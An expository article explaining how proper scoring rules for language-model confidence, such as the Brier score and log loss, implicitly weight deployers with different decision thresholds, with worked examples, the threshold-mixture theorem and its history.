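# Which decision makers a confidence training objective implicitly serves

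## What does a confidence number do for the person who relies on it?

A language model can attach a confidence to its answer, which is a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the answer is to be right. Some developers ask the model to write this number next to the answer. Others compute it from the probabilities the model assigned to the words it produced, or train a small separate predictor to estimate it from the model's internal states. A deployer is anyone, from a single reader to a hospital, who uses the number to decide whether to rely on the answer. Developers train and grade confidence with formulas that compare the stated probability with whether the answer was right. Several formulas are common, and they weigh the same mistake differently, so the developer's choice of formula affects whose decisions the confidence will serve best.

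Suppose a model gives an answer that is either right or wrong, with 80% confidence. A brainstormer, who skims suggestions and loses little on a bad one, uses anything above 10%. An analyst who pastes answers into a working draft uses anything above 50%. A clinic that writes answers straight into patient records needs 95%. At 80%, the brainstormer and the analyst use the answer, while the clinic hands the question to a member of staff.

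Thresholds this far apart occur within a single product. AWS's *The Facts on Facial Recognition with Artificial Intelligence* recommends a cutoff of 99% when police use Amazon's face-matching service and accepts 80% for a personal photo collection, although these are similarity scores, not probabilities of being right. *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records* (Munim, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a real counterpart to the clinic, a land-record system built for government offices in Bangladesh. A model drafts the typed record from a scanned page. The page gets a quick check instead of a full review only if the model assigned at least 99% confidence to every piece of text in every field. In tests on index pages from villages outside the training data, 2,702 pages (53%) passed, and 19 of them contained an error.

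### Where the threshold comes from

Let A be the cost of using a wrong answer and B the cost of leaving a right one unused, and let the other two cases cost nothing. If the confidence is p, using the answer costs (1−p)A on average and leaving it costs pB. Using is cheaper when (1−p)A < pB, which rearranges to

p > c, where c = A/(A+B).

This c is the deployer's decision threshold, the confidence at which using and leaving have the same expected cost. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the general principle of choosing whatever has the lowest expected cost given the probabilities. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives the same fraction, with false positives in place of A and false negatives in place of B.

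For the clinic, let A be 19 and B be 1, so c = 19/20 = 0.95. At 80% confidence, the expected loss is 0.2 × 19 = 3.8 from using the answer and 0.8 from leaving it, so the clinic should leave it. At 96%, the two losses are 0.76 and 0.96, so the clinic should use it. For the analyst, A and B are equal. For the brainstormer, missing a good idea is nine times as bad as using a bad one.

Two of the four cases can be given a loss of zero because only differences in loss affect the threshold. A is the loss from using a wrong answer minus the loss from leaving it, and B is the loss from leaving a right answer minus the loss from using it. If a review takes 1 minute, whether the answer was right or wrong, and undoing a wrong entry takes 20, then A is 19, B is 1 and the clinic's threshold is again 95%. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* gives a medical example in which treating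 a sick patient has a loss of 15, treating a healthy one 5, missing a sick one 95 and leaving a healthy one alone 0. That makes A = 5 and B = 95 − 15 = 80, so a doctor should intervene once the risk passes 5/85, or about 6%. The threshold depends on which mistake does more harm, so a medical setting does not by itself imply a high one.

Someone with more than two options has more than one threshold. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for a physician who can withhold treatment, treat, or order a test before deciding. The two-option case is enough for what follows.

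### The elementary threshold score

Dividing both costs by A+B changes no decision, and it turns A into c and B into 1−c. The result is the elementary threshold score, the loss of a deployer with threshold c:

- c for using a wrong answer,
- 1−c for leaving a right one unused,
- 0 otherwise.

*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) defines it in exactly this form, with an answer at p = c left unused. Some others multiply it by two, which changes only the scale. The division discards the size of the stakes, so a clinic with costs of 19,000 and 1,000 gets the same score as one with costs of 19 and 1.

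For the answer at 80%, if that confidence is accurate, the three deployers face these losses:

| Deployer | c | Decision | Loss if right | Loss if wrong | Expected loss | Expected loss of the opposite decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstormer | 0.10 | use | 0 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| Analyst | 0.50 | use | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Clinic | 0.95 | leave | 0.05 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.19 |

The last column shows the harm a misleading number can do. If the confidence had been 96% for an answer whose real chance of being correct was 80%, the clinic would have used the answer, and its expected loss would have risen from 0.04 to 0.19. The brainstormer and the analyst would not have been affected, because an error in confidence hurts a deployer only when it moves the number across that deployer's threshold.

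### Which formulas make an honest number the best one

A scoring rule assigns a loss to a stated probability once the outcome is known. It is proper if stating one's true probability minimises expected loss, and strictly proper if no other stated probability does. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the term to a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy and the idea back to at least Good in 1952. They treat scores as rewards to maximise, so their signs are the opposite of those used here.

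Squared error is the standard example. Write q for the true probability that the answer is right and p for the stated one. The loss is (1−p)² if the answer is right and p² if it is wrong, so the expected loss is

q(1−p)² + (1−q)p² = (p−q)² + q(1−q).

The expected squared error is the squared difference between the stated and true probabilities, plus a term that doesn't depend on the stated number. It is therefore lowest only when the two probabilities are equal, which makes squared error strictly proper. If the true probability is 80%, stating 80% gives an expected loss of 0.16, stating 100% gives 0.20, and stating 50% gives 0.25. Squared error used to score probabilities is called the Brier score.

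Absolute error, |y−p| with y = 1 for right and 0 for wrong, looks like a harmless variant. Its expected loss, as *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) writes it out, is

q(1−p) + (1−q)p = q + (1−2q)p,

a straight line in p. Whenever q is above one half the line slopes down and the best report is 1. Below one half the best report is 0. For a true 80%, an honest report has an expected loss of 0.32 and a report of 100% only 0.20.

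A model that had fully learned to minimise absolute error would fail two of the three deployers badly. It would report 100% for the 80% answer, and the clinic would put it in the record. It would report 0% for an idea with a 30% chance, and the brainstormer would never look at it. Only the analyst, whose threshold is one half, would lose nothing. Similar rewards have been tried on language models. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) cite one that takes the absolute difference between stated confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy, and they point out that it is not proper. The smoothing should soften the pull towards 0 and 1, since the target is no longer always 0 or 1.

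The elementary threshold score is itself proper. A deployer who acts on the true probability always ends up on the cheaper side of c. It is not strictly proper, because any other number on the same side leads to the same decision and the same loss. A model trained on the clinic's score alone would have no reason to tell an 80% answer from a 10% one, as the clinic leaves both. (A reward for right answers alone, which *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes as a standard choice for training reasoning models, is emptier still, since the stated confidence does not enter it.)

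### Calibrated numbers, and calibrated numbers of no use

The threshold formula used p as the probability that an answer is right. This is justified if the model is calibrated, meaning that answers given confidence p are right in a fraction p of cases. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) states as a theorem that with a calibrated model, the best cutoff for a deployer is the cost c itself.

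The formula can do real damage when the confidence numbers are not calibrated. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving, then had it try to solve them. Its confidence averaged 61.7% over the 87 problems in the main analysis, but it solved only nine (10.3%). Someone with a threshold just under one half who bet on all 87 would have had an average elementary threshold score of about 0.45 (lower is better), against 0.05 for ignoring the model and betting on none.

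The numbers were still useful for ranking the problems. The model solved four of the 17 problems to which it gave 75% or more, and five of the other 70. For the brainstormer, with c at 0.10, pursuing all 87 scores 0.090 on average, and pursuing only those 17 scores 0.067 (lower is better). But the brainstormer would need past results to find that cutoff, because they would pursue everything if they relied on the stated numbers alone.

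Calibration also depends on the questions. In the Bangladeshi system, 99.3% of the passed pages were correct overall, but fewer than 99% were correct in 5 of the 15 test villages.

Calibration is not enough either. A model that gets 81% of its answers right and states 81% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated. The brainstormer and the analyst use every answer and the clinic uses none, which is what each would have done knowing only the overall success rate. The equivalent in weather forecasting is the climatological forecast, which gives the long-run record for the date. Gneiting and Raftery describe such forecasts as calibrated by construction but often lacking in sharpness, meaning they spread probability too widely to be informative.

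Someone who guesses at random on four-choice questions and always reports 25% confidence is calibrated despite knowing none of the answers, and has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang et al., 2026) tested 15 models from the GPT-5, Claude 4, and Gemini 2.5 and 3.1 generations on 200 such questions, and five scored worse than that.

The 81% comes from *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026), which compared several sources of confidence for one small open model on 10,705 questions, nearly all of them reading comprehension. The model's written confidence differed from its actual accuracy by 7 percentage points on average, compared with 22 points for a predictor trained on the model's internal states. Alves and Vermeersch then looked for a cutoff on each score above which at least 95% of answers were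 right. They found none for the written confidence, which took only eight distinct values, most of them close to the overall success rate. They did find one for the predictor, and 62.1% of all answers scored above it. The predictor's scores were too low but ranked the answers well, and a standard rescaling reduced the gap to 0.6 points. Because this kind of rescaling doesn't change the ranking, it can't fix a score that ranks answers badly.

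A target of 95% accuracy among accepted answers is less strict than the clinic's threshold, though the two are easy to confuse. The target is an average, so a batch can meet it while containing answers that are much less likely to be right. For a deployer with c = 0.95, a batch that is exactly 95% right has no net benefit, because the savings on the right answers equal the losses on the wrong ones. The clinic would do better with the 97% target, at which the predictor passes 38.2% of answers. Its average elementary threshold score would then be about 0.033, compared with 0.041 if it left everything to staff (lower is better).

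A deployer can set a cutoff like this after the model is finished. The developer has to choose the training objective beforehand, and that objective reduces the model's overall behaviour to one number, while deployers' thresholds may lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose one model overstates an 80% answer as 96% and another overstates a 40% answer as 56%. Of the three deployers, the first mistake harms only the clinic and the second harms only the analyst. Squared error adds the same expected penalty for both, 0.026. Log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is also strictly proper, but it adds 0.176 for the first and 0.052 for the second. Every proper scoring rule is a weighted sum of elementary threshold scores, so each one determines how much the clinic's losses count relative to the analyst's, whether or not the developer had either of them in mind.

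## Why is every proper scoring rule a mixture of threshold decisions?

When deployers with different decision thresholds all act on the same confidence, a weighted sum of their elementary threshold scores is a proper scoring rule, whatever the weights. Less obviously, every proper scoring rule can be built this way, apart from some oddities at the endpoints.

### The theorem

Write S(p,1) for the loss when the model states confidence p and the answer is right, and S(p,0) for the loss when it is wrong. Let full confidence in what actually happens cost nothing, so that S(1,1) = S(0,0) = 0. (Adding a constant to either loss changes nobody's incentives, so this gives nothing away.) A scoring rule is proper if and only if there is a non-negative function w(c), the threshold weight, with

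S(p,0) = ∫ c·w(c) dc, from c = 0 to p,

S(p,1) = ∫ (1−c)·w(c) dc, from c = p to 1.

The limits of the integrals come from who uses the answer. Deployers with thresholds below p use it and are harmed if it is wrong, while those with thresholds of p or more don't use it and lose out if it is right.

Squared error has the constant weight w(c) = 2. At 80% confidence, integrating 2c from 0 to 0.8 gives 0.64, which is 0.8², and integrating 2(1−c) from 0.8 to 1 gives 0.04, which is 0.2². The 0.64 includes the losses of the brainstormer and the analyst, whose thresholds are below 0.8, and the 0.04 includes those of the clinic, whose threshold is above 0.8.

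### Why any mixture is proper

Let q be the true probability that the answer is right. The expected loss from stating p is

L(q,p) = q·S(p,1) + (1−q)·S(p,0).

A mixture's expected score is the weighted sum of the deployers' expected elementary scores. Each elementary score is proper, so stating q minimises every term and therefore the sum.

The argument works for any mix of proper scoring rules, so half of squared error plus half of log loss is also proper. The weights must be non-negative, because a negative weight on the clinic would lower the total loss whenever the clinic made a mistake. Each deployer's weight must also be the same for right and wrong answers. A rule discussed below breaks this condition.

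### Why nothing else is proper

Now suppose a rule is proper and both of its losses are smooth functions of p. A prime denotes the derivative with respect to p.

1. For a fixed q, the slope of the expected loss is q·S'(p,1) + (1−q)·S'(p,0). Honesty minimises the expected loss, so the slope is zero at p = q. That holds for every q strictly between 0 and 1, which means p·S'(p,1) + (1−p)·S'(p,0) = 0 for every such p.
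2. Dividing by p(1−p) and rearranging gives S'(p,0)/p = −S'(p,1)/(1−p). Call this common value w(p).
3. So S'(p,0) = p·w(p) and S'(p,1) = −(1−p)·w(p). Integrating the first from 0 to p and the second from p to 1 gives the two formulas of the theorem.
4. It remains to rule out negative weights. Putting step 3 back into the slope from step 1 gives (p−q)·w(p). If w were negative over some stretch of confidences, then for a q inside that stretch, stating slightly more than q would lower the expected loss, and the rule would not be proper.

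*Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) gives an accessible proof along these lines, written for accuracy to be maximised and not for losses.

Step 2 also gives a quick test for propriety. Absolute error has S(p,0) = p and S(p,1) = 1−p, so the two ratios are 1/p and 1/(1−p), which agree only at one half. Absolute error therefore gives a deployer with threshold c a weight of 1/c when the answer is wrong and 1/(1−c) when it is right. For the clinic, these weights are about 1.05 and 20. Multiplying them by its losses of 0.95 and 0.05 makes both mistakes count as 1, and the same happens at every other threshold. Absolute error thus represents deployers who start using the answer at different confidences but all find the two mistakes equally bad. As a group, they do best if everyone uses any answer that is more likely right than wrong, so the best report jumps to 100% as soon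 as q passes one half.

The same step shows how to repair it. For the loss on a wrong answer to be p, w(c) must be 1/c. The only matching loss for a right answer is then the integral of (1−c)/c from p to 1, which is p − 1 − ln p. When the true probability is 80%, the expected loss is now 0.179 for an honest report, 0.200 for a report of 100% and 0.255 for a report of 50%. More generally, Reid and Williamson (2018) point out in *Composite Binary Losses* that either loss of a proper rule determines the other.

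### What a misstated confidence costs

The slope in step 4 is worth a second look, because it gives the price of every possible error. Integrating it from the true probability to the stated one gives

L(q,p) − L(q,q) = ∫ (c−q)·w(c) dc, from c = q to p.

If the stated probability p is below the true probability q, the expected loss is the integral of (q−c)·w(c) from p to q. The integral covers only thresholds between the true and stated probabilities, because only deployers with those thresholds change their decisions. A deployer with threshold c in that range loses |c − q| on average. For example, when the stated probability is 96% and the true probability is 80%, the clinic, whose threshold is 0.95, loses 0.15. Someone with a threshold of 0.81 also decides wrongly but loses only 0.01, because the two options are almost equally good for them at a true probability of 80%.

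For a small error, the weight hardly changes across the gap, and the cost is about

½·w(q)·(p−q)².

With w = 2 this is exactly the (p−q)² of squared error, for errors of any size. For other rules it is an approximation and can be a bad one. Under log loss, whose weight is 1/(c(1−c)), stating 82% when the true probability is 80% raises the expected loss by 0.00132, close to the approximate 0.00125. Stating 96% raises it by 0.176, more than twice the approximate 0.080, because the increase depends on the weight at every threshold between the two probabilities, and the weight rises from 6.25 at 0.80 to about 26 at 0.96.

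### Savage's form

An older description of proper rules uses a single curve instead of a crowd. Let H(q) = L(q,q) be the expected loss from an honest report. For a fixed stated p, the expected loss L(q,p) is a straight line in q, running from S(p,0) at q = 0 to S(p,1) at q = 1. If the rule is proper, no such line ever passes below the curve H, and the line for p touches the curve at q = p. A smooth curve that lies under all its tangents is concave, so −H is convex. The two losses are the heights of the tangent at its two ends:

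S(p,1) = H(p) + (1−p)·H'(p),

S(p,0) = H(p) − p·H'(p).

Any concave H produces a proper rule in this way. This is Savage's form, named after the statistician Leonard Savage. Differentiating the formula for S(p,0) gives S'(p,0) = −p·H''(p), and comparing that with step 3 of the proof gives w(p) = −H''(p). The threshold weight therefore measures how sharply the honest-loss curve H bends at each point.

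For squared error, H(q) = q(1−q), which bends equally everywhere. For a single deployer, H(q) is the smaller of c(1−q), the expected loss from using the answer, and (1−c)q, the expected loss from leaving it. Its graph is a tent of two straight lines that bends only at the corner, where q = c. The theorem amounts to the fact that any smooth concave curve that is zero at both ends is a sum of such tents. The extra expected loss from misreporting is the vertical gap at q between the curve and the tangent drawn at p, which is called a Bregman divergence.

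The curve H and the weight w are equivalent descriptions of a smooth rule, but w is easier to compare across rules. Adding a straight line to H changes the two losses only by constants and does not change w, so different curves can represent what is in practice the same rule. Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments*, prefer weight functions because if two weight functions match, so do the losses. Ehm and colleagues prove that each rule has a unique set of weights. They also show that, once the total weight is fixed, an elementary threshold score is not an average of any two other rules, so it can't be decomposed further.

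### Jumps, gaps and infinite weights

The proof assumed smooth losses for convenience. In *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane state a version of the theorem that doesn't need smoothness. It replaces w(c) dc with a measure, which can also place a point mass, a lump of weight, on a single threshold. With a point mass of size m at c, the loss for a wrong answer rises by c·m as the confidence passes c, and the loss for a right answer drops by (1−c)·m. One of their examples is squared error plus an extra ½ for a wrong answer above 50% confidence and for a right answer at or below it, which amounts to adding one analyst with a threshold of 50%. The rule is strictly proper despite the jump. If an answer's true probability is exactly one half, the two jumps cancel in expectation, because the analyst is indifferent.

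Their version requires the losses to have a lower limit and to be finite for every confidence strictly between 0 and 1. A rule that breaks the second condition is proper only if at least one of its two losses is infinite at every confidence, which makes it useless for telling reports apart. An answer at p = c is again left unused. The loss for a right answer may rise gradually to infinity as p falls to 0, but it may not jump there.

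The remaining condition is that the loss for a wrong answer must shrink to zero as p approaches 0, and the loss for a right answer must shrink to zero as p approaches 1. Schervish and colleagues give a strictly proper rule that violates this. Its loss for a wrong answer is 0 at a confidence of exactly 0 but 1+p at any higher confidence. No mixture of deployers produces that jump, because only someone with c = 0 changes their decision at 0, and that person loses nothing by using a wrong answer. Savage's form does cover the rule, with a curve H that drops suddenly at its left end. Gneiting and Raftery note that Savage's form, stated rigorously, applies to more rules than the threshold version does. The two forms differ only at endpoints and in how they handle ties at a jump, so the difference has little bearing on whose decisions a rule favours.

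The total weight can be infinite, as long as it is finite between any two thresholds strictly inside 0 and 1. Log loss, for example, has infinite weight near 0 and near 1, which lets its penalty for a confident error grow without limit.

A scoring rule is strictly proper only if every interval of thresholds carries some weight. The weight can be zero at isolated points, but if it is zero across an interval, neither the loss for a right answer nor the loss for a wrong one changes with confidence inside that interval. Another rule from Schervish and colleagues has such a gap. It agrees with squared error above 50% confidence, but below 50% it gives a fixed loss of ½ for a right answer and zero for a wrong one. Its weight is 2 on thresholds above one half, with a point mass of ½ at one half and nothing below. This rule would not train a model to separate a 10% answer from a 40% one, so it would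 not help the brainstormer, whose threshold is 0.10.

A scoring rule can be strictly proper and still barely change across a wide range of forecasts. Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, plot a rule with nearly all its weight around a threshold of 0.25. Under this rule, forecasters who always say 85% and those who always say 50% get nearly equal scores. They suggest calling such a rule "practically non-strict".

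### More than two actions

So far every deployer has had two options, but many can also do something in between, such as having the answer checked. Suppose that using a wrong answer gives a loss of 10, discarding a right one gives a loss of 5, and checking gives a loss of 1 whether or not the answer is right. Using a right answer or discarding a wrong one gives no loss. If the true probability that the answer is right is q, the expected losses are 10(1−q) for using it, 1 for checking it and 5q for discarding it. The expected loss is lowest for discarding when q is below 0.2, for checking when q is between 0.2 and 0.9, and for using when q is above 0.9.

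This deployer has two thresholds, and their loss is exactly 5 times the elementary threshold score at 0.2 plus 10 times the one at 0.9:

| Confidence | Action | Loss if right | As a sum | Loss if wrong | As a sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.2 | discard | 5 | 5 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.1 | 0 | 0 + 0 |
| above 0.2, up to 0.9 | check | 1 | 0 + 10 × 0.1 | 1 | 5 × 0.2 + 0 |
| above 0.9 | use | 0 | 0 + 0 | 10 | 5 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.9 |

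The multipliers come from treating each step towards more reliance as a two-option decision. Moving from discarding to checking raises the loss by 1 if the answer is wrong and lowers it by 4 if it is right, so A = 1, B = 4, the threshold is 1/5 and the multiplier is A+B = 5. Moving from checking to using raises the loss by 9 if the answer is wrong and lowers it by 1 if it is right, so the threshold is 9/10 and the multiplier is 10. Savage's curve, H(q), gives the same numbers. It is the lowest of the three expected losses, so it rises with slope 5, stays flat and then falls with slope −10. The slope changes by 5 at 0.2 and by 10 at 0.9.

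An option that never has the lowest expected cost can be removed. If checking cost 4, the two steps would have thresholds of 0.8 and 0.6, in the wrong order, so the deployer would never check. The choice would then be between discarding and using, with a threshold of 2/3 and a multiplier of 15.

In *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, Levinstein (2017) describes a character who can carry an umbrella, wear a raincoat or stay at home, and simplifies the choice to umbrella or no umbrella. This works when the umbrella is best on one side of a single threshold. Checking is best only in a middle range, so it takes two thresholds to describe, but adding up the steps still works. With more options between discarding and using (a quick look, a careful read, a second opinion), the deployer has more thresholds and smaller multipliers, and a continuous range of options can give a smooth w(c)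 for one person.

A deployer with finitely many options never produces a strictly proper rule alone. In the example, reports of 30% and 80% both lead to a check, so they incur the same loss. Levinstein shows that any finite sum of thresholds gives a proper rule, but one under which all reports between two neighbouring thresholds are equally good.

### Where the result came from

The first version came from educational testing. Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966), in *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*, wanted to score students on the probabilities they gave to possible answers, so that only an honest report would maximise a student's expected score. Shuford and colleagues derived the necessary and sufficient condition for questions with two possible answers, and a method for generating a practically endless supply of scoring systems. Reid and Williamson credit them with the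 condition in step 2 of the proof, which relates the two losses to one function.

Savage's 1971 paper added the convex function and went beyond right-or-wrong outcomes. According to Ehm and colleagues, Savage showed that the same form covers the scoring functions that reward an honest forecast of an average, such as the average of tomorrow's possible wind speeds. Savage was not fully satisfied with the treatment of probabilities and called one version of the formula "figurative". Gneiting and Raftery later stated the result rigorously for any finite number of outcomes and named the theorem after both Savage and McCarthy, who had published on the subject in 1956.

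Schervish's *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989) brought deployers into the theory by using choices between two actions to compare forecasters. Schervish also proved the integral formula without assuming smooth losses. The weight in the formula then had a practical meaning, which was how relevant each cost ratio is to the comparison.

Machine-learning researchers used the result to design losses. Reid and Williamson identified the elementary scores with the cost-weighted error counts used in classification, and used weight functions to connect scoring rules with measures of information and standard plots of classifier performance. In *Composite Binary Losses* they also show how to derive a proper rule by choosing a weight function w and integrating it twice. A developer who knows which thresholds matter can therefore start from the weights instead of picking a familiar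 formula and finding out afterwards which decision makers it favours.

Philosophers who measure how close a person's beliefs are to the truth came to the theorem with a different puzzle. They usually insist on strictly proper rules, but absolute error also looks like a reasonable measure of distance, and it is hard to explain what is wrong with it by appealing to accuracy alone. Levinstein answers that beliefs are for guiding action. Someone who doesn't yet know which decisions they will face can average the losses over the ones they expect, and the result is always a proper rule, though the specific rule depends on those decisions.

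## Which deployers do log loss and the Brier score weight most?

Log loss and the Brier score are the two best-known strictly proper rules, and the integrals of the theorem show which thresholds each one favours. For the constant weight w(c) = 2, they are

S(p,0) = ∫ 2c dc, from c = 0 to p, which equals p²,

S(p,1) = ∫ 2(1−c) dc, from c = p to 1, which equals (1−p)².

That is the Brier score. For w(c) = 1/(c(1−c)), one factor cancels in each integral:

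S(p,0) = ∫ 1/(1−c) dc, from c = 0 to p, which equals −ln(1−p),

S(p,1) = ∫ 1/c dc, from c = p to 1, which equals −ln p.

Log loss gives the clinic the most weight, about 21, compared with about 11 for the brainstormer and 4 for the analyst. The Brier score gives all three the same weight of 2.

Some published statements drop the 2 from the Brier score's weight. Flores and colleagues write the Brier score as the plain average of deployers' losses over evenly spread thresholds, and Merkle and Steyvers give its weight as 1. With losses of c and 1−c, a weight of 1 produces half the squared error, as a table of weights in Reid and Williamson correctly shows. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, get the full Brier score from a uniform weight because they put the 2 inside the elementary score. Dropping the 2 never changes which of two models has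 the better Brier score, but it distorts comparisons with log loss, which would seem to give the analyst four times as much weight as the Brier score does, when it actually gives twice as much.

Log loss puts at least twice as much weight as the Brier score on every threshold. The ratio is lowest, at two, for the analyst, whose threshold is where log loss has its least weight. But multiplying a rule by a constant changes neither the best report nor the ranking of models, so the useful comparison is how each rule distributes its weight across thresholds.

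### Even over thresholds, or even over cost ratios

The odds of a threshold, c/(1−c), equal A/B, the cost of using a wrong answer divided by the cost of leaving a right one unused. The log-odds, ln(c/(1−c)), are the logarithm of that cost ratio, and their derivative with respect to c is 1/(c(1−c)), exactly the weight of log loss. Log loss is therefore uniform over the log-odds of the threshold. Every tenfold step in the cost ratio gets the same weight, ln 10 or about 2.30:

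| Cost ratio A/B | Thresholds | Brier weight | Log loss weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 0.500 to 0.909 | 0.82 | 2.30 |
| 10 to 100 | 0.909 to 0.990 | 0.16 | 2.30 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 0.990 to 0.999 | 0.018 | 2.30 |

A developer who knew nothing about the deployers could defend either rule as impartial. Weighting all thresholds equally gives the Brier score, while weighting all values of the logarithm of the cost ratio equally gives log loss. The two rules therefore give the clinic very different weights.

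Here is how each rule divides its weight among thresholds between 0.01 and 0.99:

| Thresholds | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.10 | 9.2% | 26.1% |
| 0.10 to 0.40 | 30.6% | 19.5% |
| 0.40 to 0.60 | 20.4% | 8.8% |
| 0.60 to 0.90 | 30.6% | 19.5% |
| 0.90 to 0.99 | 9.2% | 26.1% |

Log loss puts 26% of its weight on thresholds of 0.9 and above, while the Brier score puts 9% there. On thresholds from 0.4 to 0.6, around the analyst's threshold, log loss puts 9% and the Brier score puts 20%. A loss used in boosting, a method that combines many weak classifiers, is more lopsided than log loss. Reid and Williamson list its weight as 1/(c(1−c))^(3/2), which puts 36% on thresholds of 0.9 and above and 4% on those from 0.4 to 0.6.

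Log loss has infinite total weight on the full interval from 0 to 1, so shares can only be computed over a range that stops short of both ends. Between ε and 1−ε the total is 2·ln((1−ε)/ε), which is 9.2 for ε = 0.01, 13.8 for ε = 0.001 and 27.6 for ε = one in a million. Across these three ranges, the share above 0.9 grows from 26% to 34% to 42%, approaching one half as ε shrinks, while the share between 0.40 and 0.60 falls from 9% to 6% to 3%. Under the Brier score, the share above 0.9 never exceeds 10%. The ratio between two fixed bands doesn't depend on the range. Thresholds from 0.90 to 0.99 have about three times the weight of those from 0.40 to 0.60 under log loss, and less than half their weight under the Brier score.

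Log loss can be finite even though its total weight is infinite. Near c = 0 the weight is about 1/c, but a deployer there loses only c by using a wrong answer, so the weighted loss is about 1. Near c = 1 the weight is about 1/(1−c), and a deployer there loses almost 1 by using a wrong answer. If a model assigns 100% confidence to a wrong answer, it misleads all of those deployers, and the sum of their weighted losses is infinite. The same happens near c = 0 when a model assigns 0% confidence to a right answer.

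### Accuracy at a cut-off of one half

Developers often grade confidence by a cruder measure, the share of cases in which confidence is above one half for a right answer or below one half for a wrong one. This differs from the share of answers the model gets right. The matching loss is 1 for each case on the wrong side of one half. Since the elementary threshold score at c = ½ is ½ for either mistake, a point mass of 2 at that threshold, with zero weight on all others, reproduces this loss.

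Accuracy gives all the weight to the analyst. The clinic could receive 96% for every answer whose real chance of being correct was 80%, and measured accuracy would not change. Flores and colleagues used a language model to classify the metrics in 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences held in 2024. At two of the conferences, more than half of the papers on binary classifiers reported accuracy, while fewer than 15% reported the Brier score, log loss or a similar rule.

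### Two errors of the same size

Suppose a model states 0.54 for answers whose true probability is 0.50, and 0.99 for answers whose true probability is 0.95. Both errors overstate by 0.04, so the Brier score adds 0.04² = 0.0016 to the expected loss for each. Log loss adds

0.50·ln(0.50/0.54) + 0.50·ln(0.50/0.46) ≈ 0.0032

for the first and

0.95·ln(0.95/0.99) + 0.05·ln(0.05/0.01) ≈ 0.041

for the second, almost 13 times as much. Accuracy at one half adds nothing for either.

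The first error changes the decisions of deployers with thresholds between 0.50 and 0.54, and the second changes those of deployers with thresholds between 0.95 and 0.99. A deployer with a threshold of 0.53 loses 0.03 on average from the first error, and one with a threshold of 0.98 loses the same from the second. Because the elementary losses are the same, only the weights can make the penalties differ. Under log loss, the weight is about 4 throughout the first range and rises from 21 to 101 across the second. If two otherwise similar models made these errors on equally many answers, one making the first and the other the second, the Brier score would add the same penalty to both, while log loss would penalise the model making the second error much more.

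The steep climb also makes the direction of an error matter. When the true probability is 0.95, stating 0.91 adds 0.011 to the expected log loss, about a quarter of what stating 0.99 adds. Either error adds 0.0016 to the expected Brier score. Near the top of the scale, log loss therefore penalizes overconfidence much more than underconfidence, which suits the clinic because its more serious mistake is using a wrong answer.

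### Murphy's weather users

Meteorologists derived the Brier score's uniform weight by starting with the people who use forecasts, and Allan Murphy published the result in 1966. Palmer and Richardson explain it in *Decisions, decisions…!* (2014) with the example of a user who can pay a cost C to avoid a loss L from bad weather. The user should pay whenever the probability of bad weather exceeds C/L. Paying needlessly wastes C, and failing to pay when the weather turns bad costs L−C more than paying would have. In the notation used here, A = C, B = L−C and c = C/L.

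The value of a forecast is the money it saves compared with knowing only how often the bad weather occurs, divided by what a perfect forecast would save. Murphy showed that if users' cost-loss ratios spread uniformly from 0 to 1, the forecast's overall value to them equals its Brier skill score, which is

1 − (Brier score of the forecast)/(Brier score of the long-run frequency).

If every user has the same loss L, the group's average extra expense compared with perfect forecasts is L/2 times the Brier score, whether users rely on the forecast or on the long-run frequency, so L/2 cancels in the ratio. The savings have to be added across users before dividing, since averaging each user's percentage would give a different number. Unequal losses would change the weights just as unequal numbers of users would.

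Real users' cost-loss ratios do not seem to be evenly spread. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* lists ratios from earlier studies: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for choosing how much fuel an aircraft carries, and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. These all fall between 0.01 and 0.125, a band with 12% of the Brier weight and 29% of the log loss weight on the range used above. These users watch for a bad event, which for a deployer is a wrong answer. A deployer who steps in once the chance of error passes 3% has a decision threshold of 0.97 on the chance that the answer is right. Both rules are symmetric around one half, so the band from 0.875 to 0.99 has the same shares of the weight.

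A uniform average over cost-loss ratios can hide most of a forecast's usefulness to people with low ratios. Richardson gives the example of five-day forecasts of more than 20 mm of rain in a day, which happened in about 2% of cases. The Brier skill score was only 0.06, but the users who benefited most, those with low cost-loss ratios, could get around 60% of the savings that perfect forecasts would bring. The choice of score can also affect how many times a weather centre runs its model from slightly different starting conditions to estimate probabilities. In an idealised study that Richardson describes, the Brier skill score improved little beyond 30 to 50 runs, while a score weighted towards low cost-loss ratios improved up to several hundred runs for a rare event. A centre guided by the Brier score alone would therefore use too few runs to serve the orchards well.

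### The quarrel over log loss

Selten (1998), in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*, found the value judgement in log loss unacceptable. Log loss gives great weight to small differences between tiny probabilities, and it makes giving zero probability to something that then happens "an unforgivable sin".

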